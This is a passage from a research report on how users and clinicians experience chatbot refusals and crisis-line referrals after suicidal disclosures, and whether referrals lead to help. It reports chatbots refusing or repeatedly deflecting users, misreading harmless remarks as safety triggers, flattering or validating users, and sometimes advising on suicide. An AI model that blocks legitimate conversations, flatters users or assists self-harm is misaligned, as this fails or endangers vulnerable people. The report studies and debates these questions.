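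The claim that shame leads people to avoid human help matters most to the argument against refusing, but it has the least support. Ni and Yang defend it by analogy with medicine, where patients harmed by treatment may lose trust in those who provide it. The analogy makes the claim plausible. But while a person who feels let down by a doctor has a reason to distrust doctors, it is less obvious why someone let down by software should distrust a sister or a crisis counsellor.

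### Hurt that is not a rupture

In a rupture, the user draws a conclusion about the relationship, such as "it doesn't care about me" or "I should never have said that". A user can also react badly to a refusal without a rupture. If a man writes that his workload is killing him and gets a crisis line in reply, the chatbot has misunderstood a figure of speech, and he should be able to correct it in one sentence. A user who asks for lethal-means information and doesn't get it has been denied a service, and may be furious without ever having trusted the chatbot. Someone who hoped for insight and got generalities is disappointed in the chatbot as a tool.

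Disagreements over the task of therapy and strains in the bond can overlap. Safran and colleagues count feeling misunderstood as a strain in the bond, and they note that a patient whose therapist will not negotiate the task may come to feel disrespected. Lee and colleagues distinguish the breakdowns that engineers usually study, such as a voice assistant mishearing a command, from relational ones, in which the reply is fluent and accurate but the user still feels dismissed. They also say it is still unclear how a framework built for human therapists applies to conversations with AI.

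One way to tell these reactions apart is to ask what would have put things right. The man with the workload needed a correction, and the disappointed user needed a better answer. A user who has suffered a rupture would still want some acknowledgement of what happened. If researchers ask only whether a refusal felt bad, they will count all of these people together, and premise 2 will look better supported than it is.

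### Two users

Suppose a man has talked to a companion chatbot most evenings for eight months. One night he tells it that he no longer wants to be alive, and it replies with stock phrases and a number to call. He and the chatbot never formally agreed on anything, but their relationship has some counterpart to each part of the alliance: he feels a bond, they have a settled way of talking, and the talks have the loose purpose of getting him through the evening. The reply breaks the routine and makes him doubt the bond, so "rupture" is a fair description.

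It is harder to see how he and the chatbot would repair the rupture. If the chatbot returns to its usual tone ten minutes later and never mentions the episode, he may be relieved, but he has also learned which subject to avoid. It is also unclear what the model could truthfully acknowledge, since another model or program may have written the message that hurt him.

The woman who wrote to a chatbot at two in the morning, by contrast, had no bond with it to rupture, only the hope that it would answer. The path that Ni and Yang describe begins with warm replies that make the user feel safe, and she had received none. She may still be badly hurt, because she told somebody for the first time and was given a phone number. Critics of refusal can make a strong case that she needed a better first reply without using the idea of rupture, and they would do better to leave it out.

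The September audit by Nepal and colleagues is closer to her situation than to his, because its scripted user also had no history with the chatbot. Its finding that most models offer to keep talking is therefore good news for people like her, but it is much weaker evidence of how a companion chatbot will respond to someone who has used it for eight months.

### Objections to the analogy

Some would object that a user and a chatbot have no alliance to rupture, because they share no goals, the user has not given informed consent, and the chatbot has no professional accountability. Ni and Yang concede all of this, but reply that people attribute care and intentions to chatbots anyway, and so can feel the loss of a one-sided bond. This is a good explanation of the hurt, but it does not justify applying outcome figures from therapy to chatbots, because those figures come from relationships with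 agreed goals and tasks. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures*, a study of 221 records from a training clinic, found that disagreements about goals and disagreements about tasks were each more likely to lead to a rupture than a weakening bond was. Defenders of the analogy can also use this result, since there is plainly a conflict over the task when a user wants to talk and the chatbot keeps sending him elsewhere.

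The objection is stronger when applied to repair. A chatbot can take the two quicker routes, clearing up a misunderstanding or changing what it is doing, but exploring a rupture requires more. Muran and colleagues expect therapists to use their own anxiety, anger or boredom as a guide to what is going wrong, and to share responsibility with the patient for putting it right. Ni and Yang themselves want regulators to ensure that users know a chatbot's warmth is not a genuine feeling. A chatbot that claimed to have been hurt or worried in order to complete the repair would undermine that understanding.

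Therapists are also sometimes right to cause a rupture. A clinician who believes a patient is about to attempt suicide may break confidence to protect them, and the patient may feel betrayed even if the decision was correct. Proving that refusals cause ruptures would therefore not prove that chatbots should stop refusing. Ni and Yang answer that a clinician who steps in during a crisis keeps the relationship going, with empathy and openness, whereas a chatbot ends it. They offer no evidence for this contrast, and it describes clinicians at their best.

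Even so, the comparison with a clinician who breaks confidence is a poor defence of a chatbot that gives a crisis line number and then withdraws. The clinician's patient loses some trust, but someone else learns of the danger, which usually doesn't happen after a referral-only reply. The comparison is still a good defence of declining to give lethal-means information.

A more radical objection is that the bond itself is dangerous. Several experts interviewed by Lee and colleagues feared that chatbots deepen isolation, and one described people relying on a chatbot alone for emotional connection. Sophie Rottenberg's case fits that fear. If a refusal makes a chatbot seem less like a friend, the rupture might help some users by pushing them back towards people.

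That could only happen if the user has somebody to turn to and the refusal prompts them to do so. Ni and Yang are most concerned about people whose only outlet is the chatbot because of cost, stigma or loneliness. For them, a cut-off may remove the only support they believe they have. A suicidal crisis is also a bad time to loosen a user's bond with a chatbot, and companies could do this earlier by explaining in calmer conversations what a chatbot is and what its limits are. But the objection is a reason not to assume that a warmer refusal is always safer. Ni and Yang accept that their gentler approach could keep people in high-risk conversations for longer, and they want randomised trials to check whether it does.

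## What users and clinicians say about refusals and crisis-line messages

Some people experience a chatbot's refusal as rejection, and a few describe something close to a rupture, as premise 2 predicts. But the argument against refusing is about people who have told a chatbot that they are suicidal. Researchers have surveyed or interviewed about 400 users and professionals about related experiences, and very few of their accounts describe a refusal after someone disclosed suicidal thoughts.

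### Accounts from 2024

For *It happened to be the perfect thing*, Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024) interviewed 19 people in eight countries who had used chatbots for their mental health. Most used Inflection's Pi, and most said that chatbots had improved their lives. But a majority had run into safety guardrails, such as scripted warnings about the limits of AI or advice to see a human professional. Some found these awkward, and others felt rejected. Li (a pseudonym), who was 18, said that when you show strong emotion and the AI rejects you, "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people".

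After a chatbot flagged one of his messages, A.D., 25, could not work out why and began to avoid anything that might trigger another flag. Anna, 24, told a chatbot that she was depressed and didn't know what to do next, and it told her to speak to a professional. She replied that she was writing because she had already called the local crisis line and it hadn't helped. She wanted "some acceptance and warm hug", but the chatbot kept repeating that it was only an AI and not as good as a living person.

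An explanation might have satisfied A.D., whereas Anna wanted the chatbot to respond to her, so only her complaint is plainly about the relationship.

According to Siddals and colleagues, these rejections were the closest thing to harm that their participants described, and several had received meaningful support in a crisis as long as they did not trigger a guardrail. The researchers suggest that giving every user in crisis a scripted message may be too simple an approach. Their sample offers only limited support for this idea. The participants were volunteers, mostly had milder conditions, and may have been unusually likely to have had good experiences. Siddals, who had enjoyed building and using such chatbots, did all the interviews and most of the analysis. The chatbots have also changed. Inflection moved from emotional support for consumers to services for businesses in March 2024, the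 month the interviews ended.

In *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) call this kind of refusal "denial of service". Between July and September 2024, they surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems about the psychological harm chatbots had done them, and sorted the answers into 19 harmful behaviours, including this one. One participant had asked for techniques to reduce anxiety, and the chatbot made the anxiety worse by refusing without fully explaining why or acknowledging the problem. The researchers also describe Jane, a composite based on several answers, who has a history of addiction and depression and feels unseen when a chatbot refuses to help her.

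Chandra and colleagues surveyed only people who had already had a bad experience with a chatbot, so their survey shows that refusals sometimes hurt people but not how often. Seven people with experience of mental health problems joined the researchers' workshops, and they did not ask for an end to refusals. They wanted chatbots to show empathy and ask questions before offering solutions, but also to disengage safely from some conversations. One wanted filters to stop chatbots giving medical advice at all.

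### How a refusal unfolds

Tang and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of refusals. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in August 2025, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. They conclude that people experience a refusal in five phases: they form expectations before it happens, meet the refusal, react to its wording, respond to any referral that comes with it, and decide what to do next.

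The users' expectations explain much of their anger. One man, whom the researchers call U2, had read newspaper articles about people talking to AI characters and heard friends describe wonderful conversations with ChatGPT, so he thought of it as something like a friend. When it would not discuss a subject with him, he thought, "how dare you? You're my friend". He felt angry and sad, as if he were losing someone, which is a rupture by any reasonable definition. People who know that a chatbot is a machine can still feel let down by it. U3 regarded the chatbot as a tool and knew that it was following safety protocols, but he had assumed it was on his side and felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help him in an online argument.

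U1, a woman with a disability, uses ChatGPT partly to save her limited energy for the people she is able to see. She used it for administrative tasks until one of her parents died in an accident, when she began having very personal conversations with it. She said that losing it would leave her "more alone and more sad" and would not fill her social calendar. Her answer suggests that making chatbots less friendly would not push users back towards people if they are already seeing as many people as they can.

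Both users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation became sensitive. One professional said she tells every patient in advance that she must act if she thinks they are about to end their life. Her patients can then decide what to tell her. U2 learned that his chatbot friend had limits only when he reached one.

In the second phase, the chatbot often misread what the user wanted. U5, a man over 65, remarked that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. U6 was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when she got a safety message that the chatbot could not break curses. Neither had mentioned suicide, and both mistakes were easy to correct. But U5 had already begun to wonder whose side the chatbot was on and what someone might do with what he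 had told it. A misunderstanding can therefore damage trust before the user can correct it.

### Hard and soft refusals

U1 prefers hard refusals to soft ones, whereas critics of refusal usually assume that a gentler refusal hurts less. She felt ashamed the first time a chatbot told her that it could not talk about something, but she can recognise a hard refusal and knows that something she said has set off a safeguard. In her experience, soft refusals seem kinder to people who are new to chatbots, but regular users learn to spot the stock phrases inside paragraphs that appear to continue the conversation. She called soft refusals "camouflaged" and said that this "pollutes the voice of the thing that's supposed to support you".

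U6 disliked hard refusals for much the same reason that U1 preferred them, which was that they were obviously different from the chatbot's usual replies. U1 thought it was better to know when the chatbot was refusing, but to U6 the refusals sounded like the company speaking. A chatbot that served both women would have to say openly that it was declining something and still sound the way it usually does.

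U1 most liked the wording used by Replika, a companion app. She said that instead of refusing outright, it apologises and says it is still learning how to talk about the topic. She liked this because it blames the system and not her. However, if the company has decided that its chatbot will never discuss a topic, this explanation is untrue, and a user who realises that may trust the chatbot less. U6 suggested that the chatbot could say that it makes mistakes and does not want them to hurt her, which is accurate and also takes the blame off the user.

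Only a few people expressed these preferences, and both women are experienced users who talk to chatbots for companionship. Someone disclosing suicidal thoughts to a chatbot for the first time can't compare the reply with the chatbot's usual tone, so a soft refusal may well be kinder for them.

### Objections to crisis-line messages

Crisis lines help many callers. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that they reduce callers' immediate risk. In May and June 2025, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 people in the United States who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis (not the same 53 as in Tang's study). Some said that being sent to a helpline made them more frustrated or left them feeling dismissed. People object to these messages for several reasons, only some of which a chatbot could address.

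The simplest objection to crisis-line messages is that users already know about helplines. One of Ajmani's respondents was frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and eventually went to sleep without calling. The complaint is about repetition, and a single mention of a number would not have provoked it. It still applies to the few current models that Nepal and colleagues found repeatedly recommending outside help after the user had declined.

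Other users, like Anna, have already tried the crisis line. Recommending it again ignores what they have just said. The chatbot could have asked Anna what went wrong on the call, and whether a different service or someone she knew might suit her better.

Some people fear what will happen if they call a crisis line. U1 said that calling 988 without needing it can bring the police to the door for a welfare check. The line had once checked her location, which felt to her like an invasion of privacy, and she now considers it of very limited use to her. Tang and colleagues confirm that American crisis lines may trace a caller's location and send the police when they believe someone is in imminent danger, though they don't say how often this happens. A chatbot cannot truthfully promise that a line won't do this, but it could explain when lines take such steps, so that users know before they decide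 whether to call.

Other users cannot get the care the chatbot recommends. In Ajmani's survey, 32% of respondents said they had no access to a professional or a peer at the time of their crisis, including some who had a regular therapist. One clinician told the researchers that crises also happen outside office hours. This is a good objection to telling someone to see a therapist at two in the morning, but a weaker one to suggesting a free crisis line that is staffed all night. Respondents who knew about such lines still found it easier to open a chatbot.

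U5 said it was "infantilizing" for the chatbot to tell him to see a doctor, because he knows he can see one and owns a computer and a telephone. He compared the advice to a painkiller label that tells people with a three-day headache to go to an emergency room, which he thinks almost nobody does. U1 had a related complaint about the wellness tips that sometimes accompany a refusal, saying that advice to take a walk outside can upset a person whose disability prevents it.

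Finally, some people suspect that the message exists to protect the company. A reader of Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) wrote that he used to talk to his wife when he felt suicidal, until she left him, and then to relatives, who talked about him behind his back and called the police. When he turned to Gemini, it gave him only a hotline, which he believes exists to "absolve people of guilt". Of the accounts here, his is closest to the case that critics of refusal have in mind, because he took the referral-only reply as another rejection. But he had already lost his wife and his trust in his family, so nobody can say how much the reply added to his sense of rejection.

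Better wording could deal with the repetition and condescension, and perhaps with the suspicion about motives, but it wouldn't help someone who has no therapist or has good reason to fear the police. A chatbot that stops mentioning crisis lines to spare users these irritations would also withhold the number from people who don't know it or might call this time.

### Second thoughts

Users who feel a refusal is wrong at the time may later accept the reason for it. U2, who had been very angry at losing a friend, now thinks that ChatGPT "did the right thing by telling me to seek assistance", and he wishes he had listened sooner. U3 also came to see the chatbot as just a machine trying to be safe, but he "still felt like nobody could help me". U2 may have been glad of the refusal because he had somewhere to go. He considers himself lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.

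In the survey, Tang and colleagues asked professionals and users to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Professionals gave an average of 4.07 and users 3.64. Together, the two groups rated the short-term effects (within the same day) at 3.49 and the long-term effects (over days to months or more) at 4.07. All four averages are within about half a point of neutral.

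Although the users' average rating was neutral, some thought the refusals harmful and others thought them helpful. Their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.92, close to the 2.0 expected if people had picked each of the seven numbers equally often. The gap of 0.43 between professionals and users could easily be chance, because its standard error is about 0.5 when counting one rating per person.

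Everyone rated written scenarios about somebody else, so the ratings don't measure how refusals affected the participants themselves. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support. The higher long-term score is therefore a prediction that people get over a refusal or come to benefit from it. U2's experience fits that prediction, but the survey didn't track refused users over several weeks to see whether it came true.

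Tang and colleagues searched Reddit and news coverage for terms such as "refuse", "reject" and "guardrails" and reviewed 2,791 results by hand. They found 18 first-hand accounts, which they condensed into seven scenarios. They acknowledge that these accounts were mostly negative, since people seldom post about a refusal that did them no harm. Raters therefore saw mostly complaints, yet they placed the scenarios, on average, near the middle of the scale. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals generally do serious damage, although they may badly hurt a minority.

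### Testimonials from people who were not refused

Much of the most moving testimony comes from people whose chatbot kept talking to them. Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker who was once suicidal herself, writes the website Speaking of Suicide. Under its article *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), a woman whose husband had died by suicide describes becoming isolated and suicidal, with no money for the therapy she needed. She credits ChatGPT with saving her life, and most valued being able to say openly that she was suicidal without anybody calling the police. Freedenthal has also collected stories from elsewhere, including one by an anonymous software engineer who showed ChatGPT her suicide note. ChatGPT disputed her reasons for dying one by one, drawing on what she had told it in earlier conversations.

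These accounts suggest what a user might lose to a hard refusal, but they don't show how a refusal feels. They also leave out people who would say the opposite, because those who died after talking to a chatbot can't give their accounts. By December 2025, Freedenthal knew of 11 suicides that news reports had linked to chatbots, though she stresses that a link doesn't prove cause. She calls the positive stories anecdotes, and notes that one viral post about ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack was a hoax that ChatGPT had written. But she has spoken to several people who say ChatGPT helped them, and she believes them.

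Her readers disagree with one another. One objected that it is irresponsible to suggest confiding in chatbots while they still sometimes give people advice on ending their lives. Another found chatbots' talk of suicide empty and repetitive but understood why people use them, since they are free and instant and cannot put anyone in hospital against their will. The same reader thought most crisis-line workers already sound like AI, and a chatbot's referral to a crisis line offers little new to someone who thinks so.

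### What clinicians think

Most of the clinicians in these sources understand why a bare referral hurts, but many would still give one. A therapist interviewed by Tang and colleagues said that a crisis number on its own can make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another expected a hopeless or depressed person to conclude that even the AI did not want to help. The professionals in that study still leaned towards referral. One argued that an AI, unlike a therapist in the room, cannot read a person's mood. Another wanted chatbots to defer because nobody knows how a user will interpret their words, but admitted that a user might also take a referral as the AI giving up on them.

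That admission weakens the argument, because if users may misread any reply, including a referral, the risk of misreading is no reason to prefer a referral. The case for deferring has to rest on the harm done when a reply goes wrong, particularly the chance that a chatbot's own words make a suicidal person more determined. Allen Frances, a psychiatrist whom Freedenthal quotes, makes this case. He thinks people with suicidal thoughts should not discuss them with chatbots at all, because chatbots tend to validate whatever a user believes and may turn impulses into action. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that a safer ChatGPT would be less engaging and less flattering, and that OpenAI has little commercial reason to build one.

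Freedenthal has similar fears but reaches a different conclusion. She thinks that treating suicide as a forbidden subject encourages secrecy and stigma, and that someone who has worked up the courage to mention it may feel rejected when a chatbot won't discuss it. OpenAI had announced that it was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with under-18s, even in fiction, and she worried about limiting such conversations too much. She would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, but only if it can learn never to encourage or assist suicide, and she wants them to talk to a human being as well. She and Frances disagree partly about whether a chatbot can reliably meet that condition, and partly about whom the person would talk to otherwise. Frances's advice does little harm if the person would talk to a therapist instead, but Freedenthal, who hid her own suicidal thoughts for a long time,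 knows that people often talk to nobody.

None of these clinicians wants a chatbot to provide lethal-means information. The six clinicians and ten advocates whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed saw turning to a chatbot in a crisis as a way of seeking help, and thought the chatbot should not waste that opportunity. But they regarded contact with other people as essential. One interviewee, who runs a support group, thought reaching out to people was worthwhile partly because it was difficult.

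Clinicians' remarks about chatbots also go out of date quickly. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and a co-author of the 2024 interview study, told Hepburn in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People* that a chatbot usually answers a suicidal person with "Don't talk to me, go somewhere else". The article is undated, but Hepburn's use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and mention of OpenAI's January 31 release of o3-mini place it in the first half of 2025. Torous did not think models were ready to handle people in crisis, but expected this to change as the technology improved and companies accepted more responsibility. His description no longer fits most of the models Nepal and colleagues tested in September 2026, which gave a referral and then offered to keep talking.

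Hepburn also came across a refusal unrelated to safety. When she typed that she was suicidal and needed help, Claude's app replied that she had reached her message limit and would have to wait or switch to an older model. She argues that a chatbot should always respond to an emergency, even when the user has run out of messages. The gentler wordings that users and clinicians propose would not have helped, because her message never reached a model.

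### Who answered, and who did not

The people in these studies are a poor match for the suicidal users this report is about. Of Ajmani's 53 respondents, four had turned to a chatbot while actively suicidal. Most of the others were coping with a painful event in a relationship, a worsening mental health condition or feeling overwhelmed by life. Siddals and colleagues spoke mainly to people with milder conditions. The refusals that Tang's users described in most detail concerned alcohol and ageing, prayer, and an online quarrel, and the scenarios discussed by professionals in that study included a request for methamphetamine. Someone who resents a refusal on one of these topics may react quite differently to a refusal during a suicidal crisis. They could react worse because more is at stake, or they could be too distressed to care about tone.

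All the samples are small or self-selected, and they are biased in different directions. Chandra and colleagues recruited people whom chatbots had harmed. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the charity Mental Health America and found that 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described, so the complaints about helplines come from a mostly satisfied group. Their survey took about 45 minutes, which must have put off many people who were still unwell. Someone who called the helpline and felt better might not think of the chatbot's reply as a refusal, so a search for refusals would miss them.

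The four studies are also not fully independent of one another. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote three of them, and Microsoft makes the chatbot Copilot. Because their teams overlap, those three studies are not separate confirmations, though this is no reason to doubt what the participants said. Ajmani and colleagues did not ask for transcripts, to protect their respondents' privacy, so readers know how respondents felt about the replies but not how the replies were worded. A message that someone remembers as "just call a helpline" may have begun with several paragraphs of sympathy.

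Premise 2 is therefore true of some users, but nobody knows how many. To find out, researchers would need to reach people soon after they disclosed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, read its replies, and compare the people it turned away with those it kept talking to.

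## Whether refusal ends disclosure, and whether referrals lead to help

Premise 3 is that a rupture ends disclosure. Critics of refusal predict that the woman who reads a stock message at two in the morning will close her laptop and never tell anyone again, while defenders predict that she will call the number in the message or wake her sister. Most of the evidence on these predictions comes from therapy, search engines and helplines rather than from chatbots.

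### What a refused user might do next

A refused user can leave the chatbot, stay but hide the suicidal thoughts, rephrase the message, or turn to a person. A company could not reliably use its logs to distinguish these outcomes. If a user leaves, the log ends in the same place whether she called her sister or lay awake in despair. If she stays and never mentions suicide again, she may appear to feel better when she has started to avoid the subject, as A.D. did after a chatbot flagged one of his messages.

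A user who rephrases is still disclosing, but perhaps in a less useful way. Chatbots respond better to plain statements than to hints, so someone who starts hinting after a refusal may get worse replies than before. But an indirect question isn't a sign of an earlier refusal, because people also approach painful subjects indirectly when nobody has refused them. One person Ajmani and colleagues surveyed asked a chatbot how to tell whether "a 41 year old woman" had undiagnosed bipolar disorder, instead of asking about themselves.

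Defenders of refusal hope that the user will turn to a person. U2 apparently did so, though later than he wishes he had.

The chatbot studies covered so far do not show how common each outcome is. The audits used scripted users, so they could not record how real users respond to a refusal, and the interview studies were too small to give rates. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, a review of 27 studies, cites research by Collins and colleagues in which safety guardrails harmed users by ending therapeutic conversations at critical moments. This supports the claim that cutting off a conversation can hurt users, but does not show whether those users later confided in someone else.

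### Why people hide suicidal thoughts from therapists

People often conceal suicidal thoughts from professionals, and the reason they most often give researchers is fear of what the professional will do. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, an article on safety planning, cites a study of psychotherapy clients in which 70% of those who had concealed suicidal thoughts feared practical consequences outside therapy, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation. Nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were smaller.

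Other studies report similar reasons for not disclosing. In *Non-disclosing youth*, a survey of why young people do not tell their mental health professional about suicidal thoughts, 25.9% worried that the professional would not keep this confidential. In 31 of the 90 TikTok videos analysed in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, people treated disclosure as something that gets punished, usually with a hospital stay. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was seeing a university counsellor but hesitated to be honest about her suicidal thoughts because "I don’t know what she’ll do if I tell her".

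People who conceal suicidal thoughts often hide only part of them. One participant in *I just held it to myself*, a study of people who had suicidal thoughts during pregnancy or after giving birth, told her therapist that she had thought about suicide but not how close she was to acting. A therapist can miss how much danger a patient is in even when the patient mentions suicide. A chatbot could also miss this with a user who goes on talking after a refusal.

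This research supports premise 3 in one respect, because it shows that people stop disclosing when they fear the consequences. But a chatbot cannot impose the consequence they fear most, which is being committed to hospital. That may be why some people confide in chatbots. People who contact anonymous helplines give this reason themselves. *Users' Perspectives on Crisis Helplines in Relation to Professional Mental Health Services* analysed 95 chats with a Swedish suicide helpline from 2012 to 2016. Two users confided in volunteers who did not know who they were. One wrote from a locked psychiatric ward that the more problems they described to the staff, the longer they would have to stay. The other had "learned to lie to stop the coercion".

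So a chatbot's refusal would have to give users some other reason to conceal suicidal thoughts. It might make them feel judged. In a survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 33% of respondents had turned to a chatbot because they feared judgment from the people they might have told, and a stock refusal could make the chatbot seem just as judgmental. A referral might also revive the fear of coercion. Someone who chose a chatbot because it could not call the police may feel threatened by a message recommending a service that sometimes does. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has the kind of direct evidence that exists for fear of hospitalisation.

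Clinicians try to reduce concealment by explaining what will happen after a disclosure. In *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation*, therapists who work with military clients describe telling them that suicidal thoughts do not necessarily mean going to hospital, and that therapist and client would discuss any such decision together. The therapists find this helpful, though their impressions do not show how many more clients disclose as a result. A chatbot could similarly explain what it does and does not do with a disclosure, as long as the explanation is also true of what the company does with it.

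### Help negation

Some people who fall silent after a refusal would have fallen silent anyway. Psychologists call the tendency of suicidal people to refuse or avoid help "help negation", and have proposed that it grows with the severity of the suicidal thoughts. Wilson and Deane and others suggest that suicidal thoughts and the distress that comes with them may distort thinking and make problems harder to solve, so that a person avoids help when seeking it would serve them better, according to the summary in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019).

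Help negation makes premise 3 harder to test. If the users who stop disclosing after a refusal are also the most suicidal, a simple comparison with other users would make the refusal appear responsible for silence that the illness caused. Help negation could also make a poor reply more harmful, because someone who rarely asks for help may not try again for a long time.

Data from online services only partly fit the theory. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) showed Australians an advertisement for a support website when they searched for certain terms. People who typed explicitly suicidal phrases clicked on it less often (3.5%) than people who typed phrases about general distress, such as loneliness or debt (5.1%), as help negation would predict. But once on the site, the people who had typed suicidal phrases were more likely to use it (31% against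 22%), so about 1.1% of the displays in each group led to some engagement. This is a weak test, because many of those who searched for "debt" were presumably not suicidal. In a Dutch helpline's trial of people with severe suicidal thoughts, those with more severe thoughts were neither more nor less likely to follow a link to the helpline. But everyone in the trial had already chosen to take a test for suicidal thoughts, so it would have missed the people who avoid help most.

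### What people do when they see a helpline number

Referrals do get some people to a human being, as defenders of refusal assume, but the share depends heavily on who sees the phone number and what counts as success.

Onie and colleagues ran an earlier campaign in the United States for 16 days in 2019. When people searched for any of 28 suicide-related terms, or something similar, Google could show an advertisement that led to a page with the national suicide hotline's number. The advertisement appeared 16,505 times and people clicked on it 664 times. The researchers could count 101 calls, or one for every 163 displays, at $13.57 per call. That is about five times the rate at which ordinary advertisements lead to the action the advertiser wants. This part of the study had no comparison group, and the later Australian part randomised people only between two versions of the support website,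 although the study is often described as a randomised trial.

The figure understates what a referral achieves because some people search several times, and others may call a number they remember or one from the free helpline banner that Google often shows. A chatbot's referral also comes during a conversation, so people may take it more seriously or more personally.

In the Australian campaign, the advertisement appeared 223 times to people who had searched for a specific means of suicide. It received four clicks, compared with about 11 expected at the campaign's average rate, and none led to use of the site. The numbers are tiny, but they provide no evidence that a referral alone does much for someone who has decided to die and asks a chatbot how.

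In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) analysed ten months of searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan, looking for signs that helpline notices above search results help or harm the people who see them. People who clicked on a notice were about as likely to search for suicide again as people who did not (38.6% against 40.1%). The researchers concluded that the notices do no harm and that any beneficial effect on later searches is small.

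This is reassuring for a number shown alongside other material, but less so for a referral-only reply. A search engine puts the notice above its results, whereas a chatbot that gives only a number gives it instead of an answer. The study's evidence is also weaker than its conclusion. Bing showed notices in the United States and the United Kingdom but not in Hong Kong or Taiwan, so the effect of a notice was hard to separate from the effect of location. The model's estimate of a notice's effect on what people clicked was 9.3 with a standard error of 34, which is too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction. Ajmani and colleagues cite the study as evidence that referrals from search engines seldom lead people to helplines, but Cheng and Yom-Tov could not see who called one.

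None of the 53 people whom Ajmani and colleagues surveyed reported contacting a helpline after talking to a chatbot, even when it had repeatedly recommended one. However, they had all chosen a chatbot in a crisis, and 52.8% had never tried a helpline. Helpline use is higher among people in general. *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024* reports that 17.5% of those who sought help for a mental health crisis contacted 988, while 53.2% went to health care providers and 39.8% to family or friends. A chatbot that mentions only a crisis line therefore leaves out the two sources of help that people use most.

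### Asking what stands in the way

Jaroszewski and colleagues tested whether a few automated messages could persuade more people to use crisis services. They worked with Koko, an app where users post about their troubles and reply to each other. In August and September 2017, software and human moderators identified 1,580 people whose posts suggested a crisis. A simple bot with buttons, much cruder than today's chatbots, showed all of them a list of crisis services. Half then carried on using the app. The bot asked the other half how likely they were to try the services, and 21.8% said "very likely".

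The bot asked the rest what was putting them off. Users could choose more than one reason from a menu:

- "I just want to chat" (53.1%)
- not wanting the police to come (42.5%)
- thoughts that felt too intense (30.7%)
- not trusting professionals (19.7%)
- not having a phone (13.7%)

The bot replied to each with two or three sentences that acknowledged the worry and corrected any misconception behind it. For example, it told people who feared the police that fewer than 1% of cases lead to an emergency rescue, which addresses U1's complaint about welfare checks.

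Several hours later, 48.9% of respondents in the group asked these questions said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% in the other group. At those rates, the bot would have to question about 11 people for one more to use a service. But only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up. If everyone who did not answer had used no crisis service, the rates would fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, and the bot would have to question about 23 people for one more to use a service.

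The researchers relied on what people told the bot, which makes even the lower figures uncertain. Among participants who had said they were not in crisis, 40.7% later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these people had denied a real crisis. Others may have said yes when the bot asked whether they had tried the resources it sent, even though they had not. Such false answers would inflate the figures for both groups, perhaps more for the people the bot had already pressed on the matter. One of the three researchers, Morris, co-founded Koko.

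A Dutch trial modelled on this one did not reproduce its main result. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people who had taken an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on a helpline's website, scored in the severe range and said they were not very likely to contact the helpline. Participants chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor, then read either general advice or a message tailored to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and from a person who had sought help. Of the 772 who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message and 35.7% of those given general advice followed a link to the helpline, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tailored message raised people's stated likelihood of making contact later by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, but the researchers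 could not check whether they did because the helpline is anonymous.

The two trials may be more consistent than they look. In the Dutch trial both groups answered the question about what was holding them back, whereas in the American one only the treatment group did. If being asked helps, the American trial should have found a difference and the Dutch one should not. Jaroszewski and colleagues raise a similar possibility, because people's use of a service did not depend on which worries they read about or how many. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the Dutch test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. In the trial, about 22% followed the link, even counting everyone who dropped out as not following it. The question cannot explain all of that increase, because these people had volunteered for research and saw a screen with only two buttons, one for the helpline and one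 to exit. Still, asking takes only one sentence, and Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots rarely ask people what is holding them back.

The most common answer in the Dutch trial, given by 27% of those who finished, was that their problems were not serious enough, although their average score was about 33 on a scale where 21 marks severe suicidal thoughts. People like this may read "if you are in crisis, call this number" and conclude that it is for someone else, so a chatbot could tell them that it is meant for them. On Koko, the most common answer was that people just wanted to chat, which is a reason to offer a text service as well as a phone line. Among the services that Koko's users could name afterwards, they had used the Crisis Text Line about three times as often as a suicide hotline.

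### What crisis services do for the people who reach them

A referral is worth making only if the service helps. The evidence suggests that it usually does in the short term. Researchers mostly measure this by asking people how they feel before and after a conversation. A study of online crisis chats by Gould and colleagues, which the Swedish researchers cite, found that users reported less distress and felt less suicidal afterwards. Such comparisons probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because people get in touch when they feel worst, and some would have felt better an hour later without talking to anyone.

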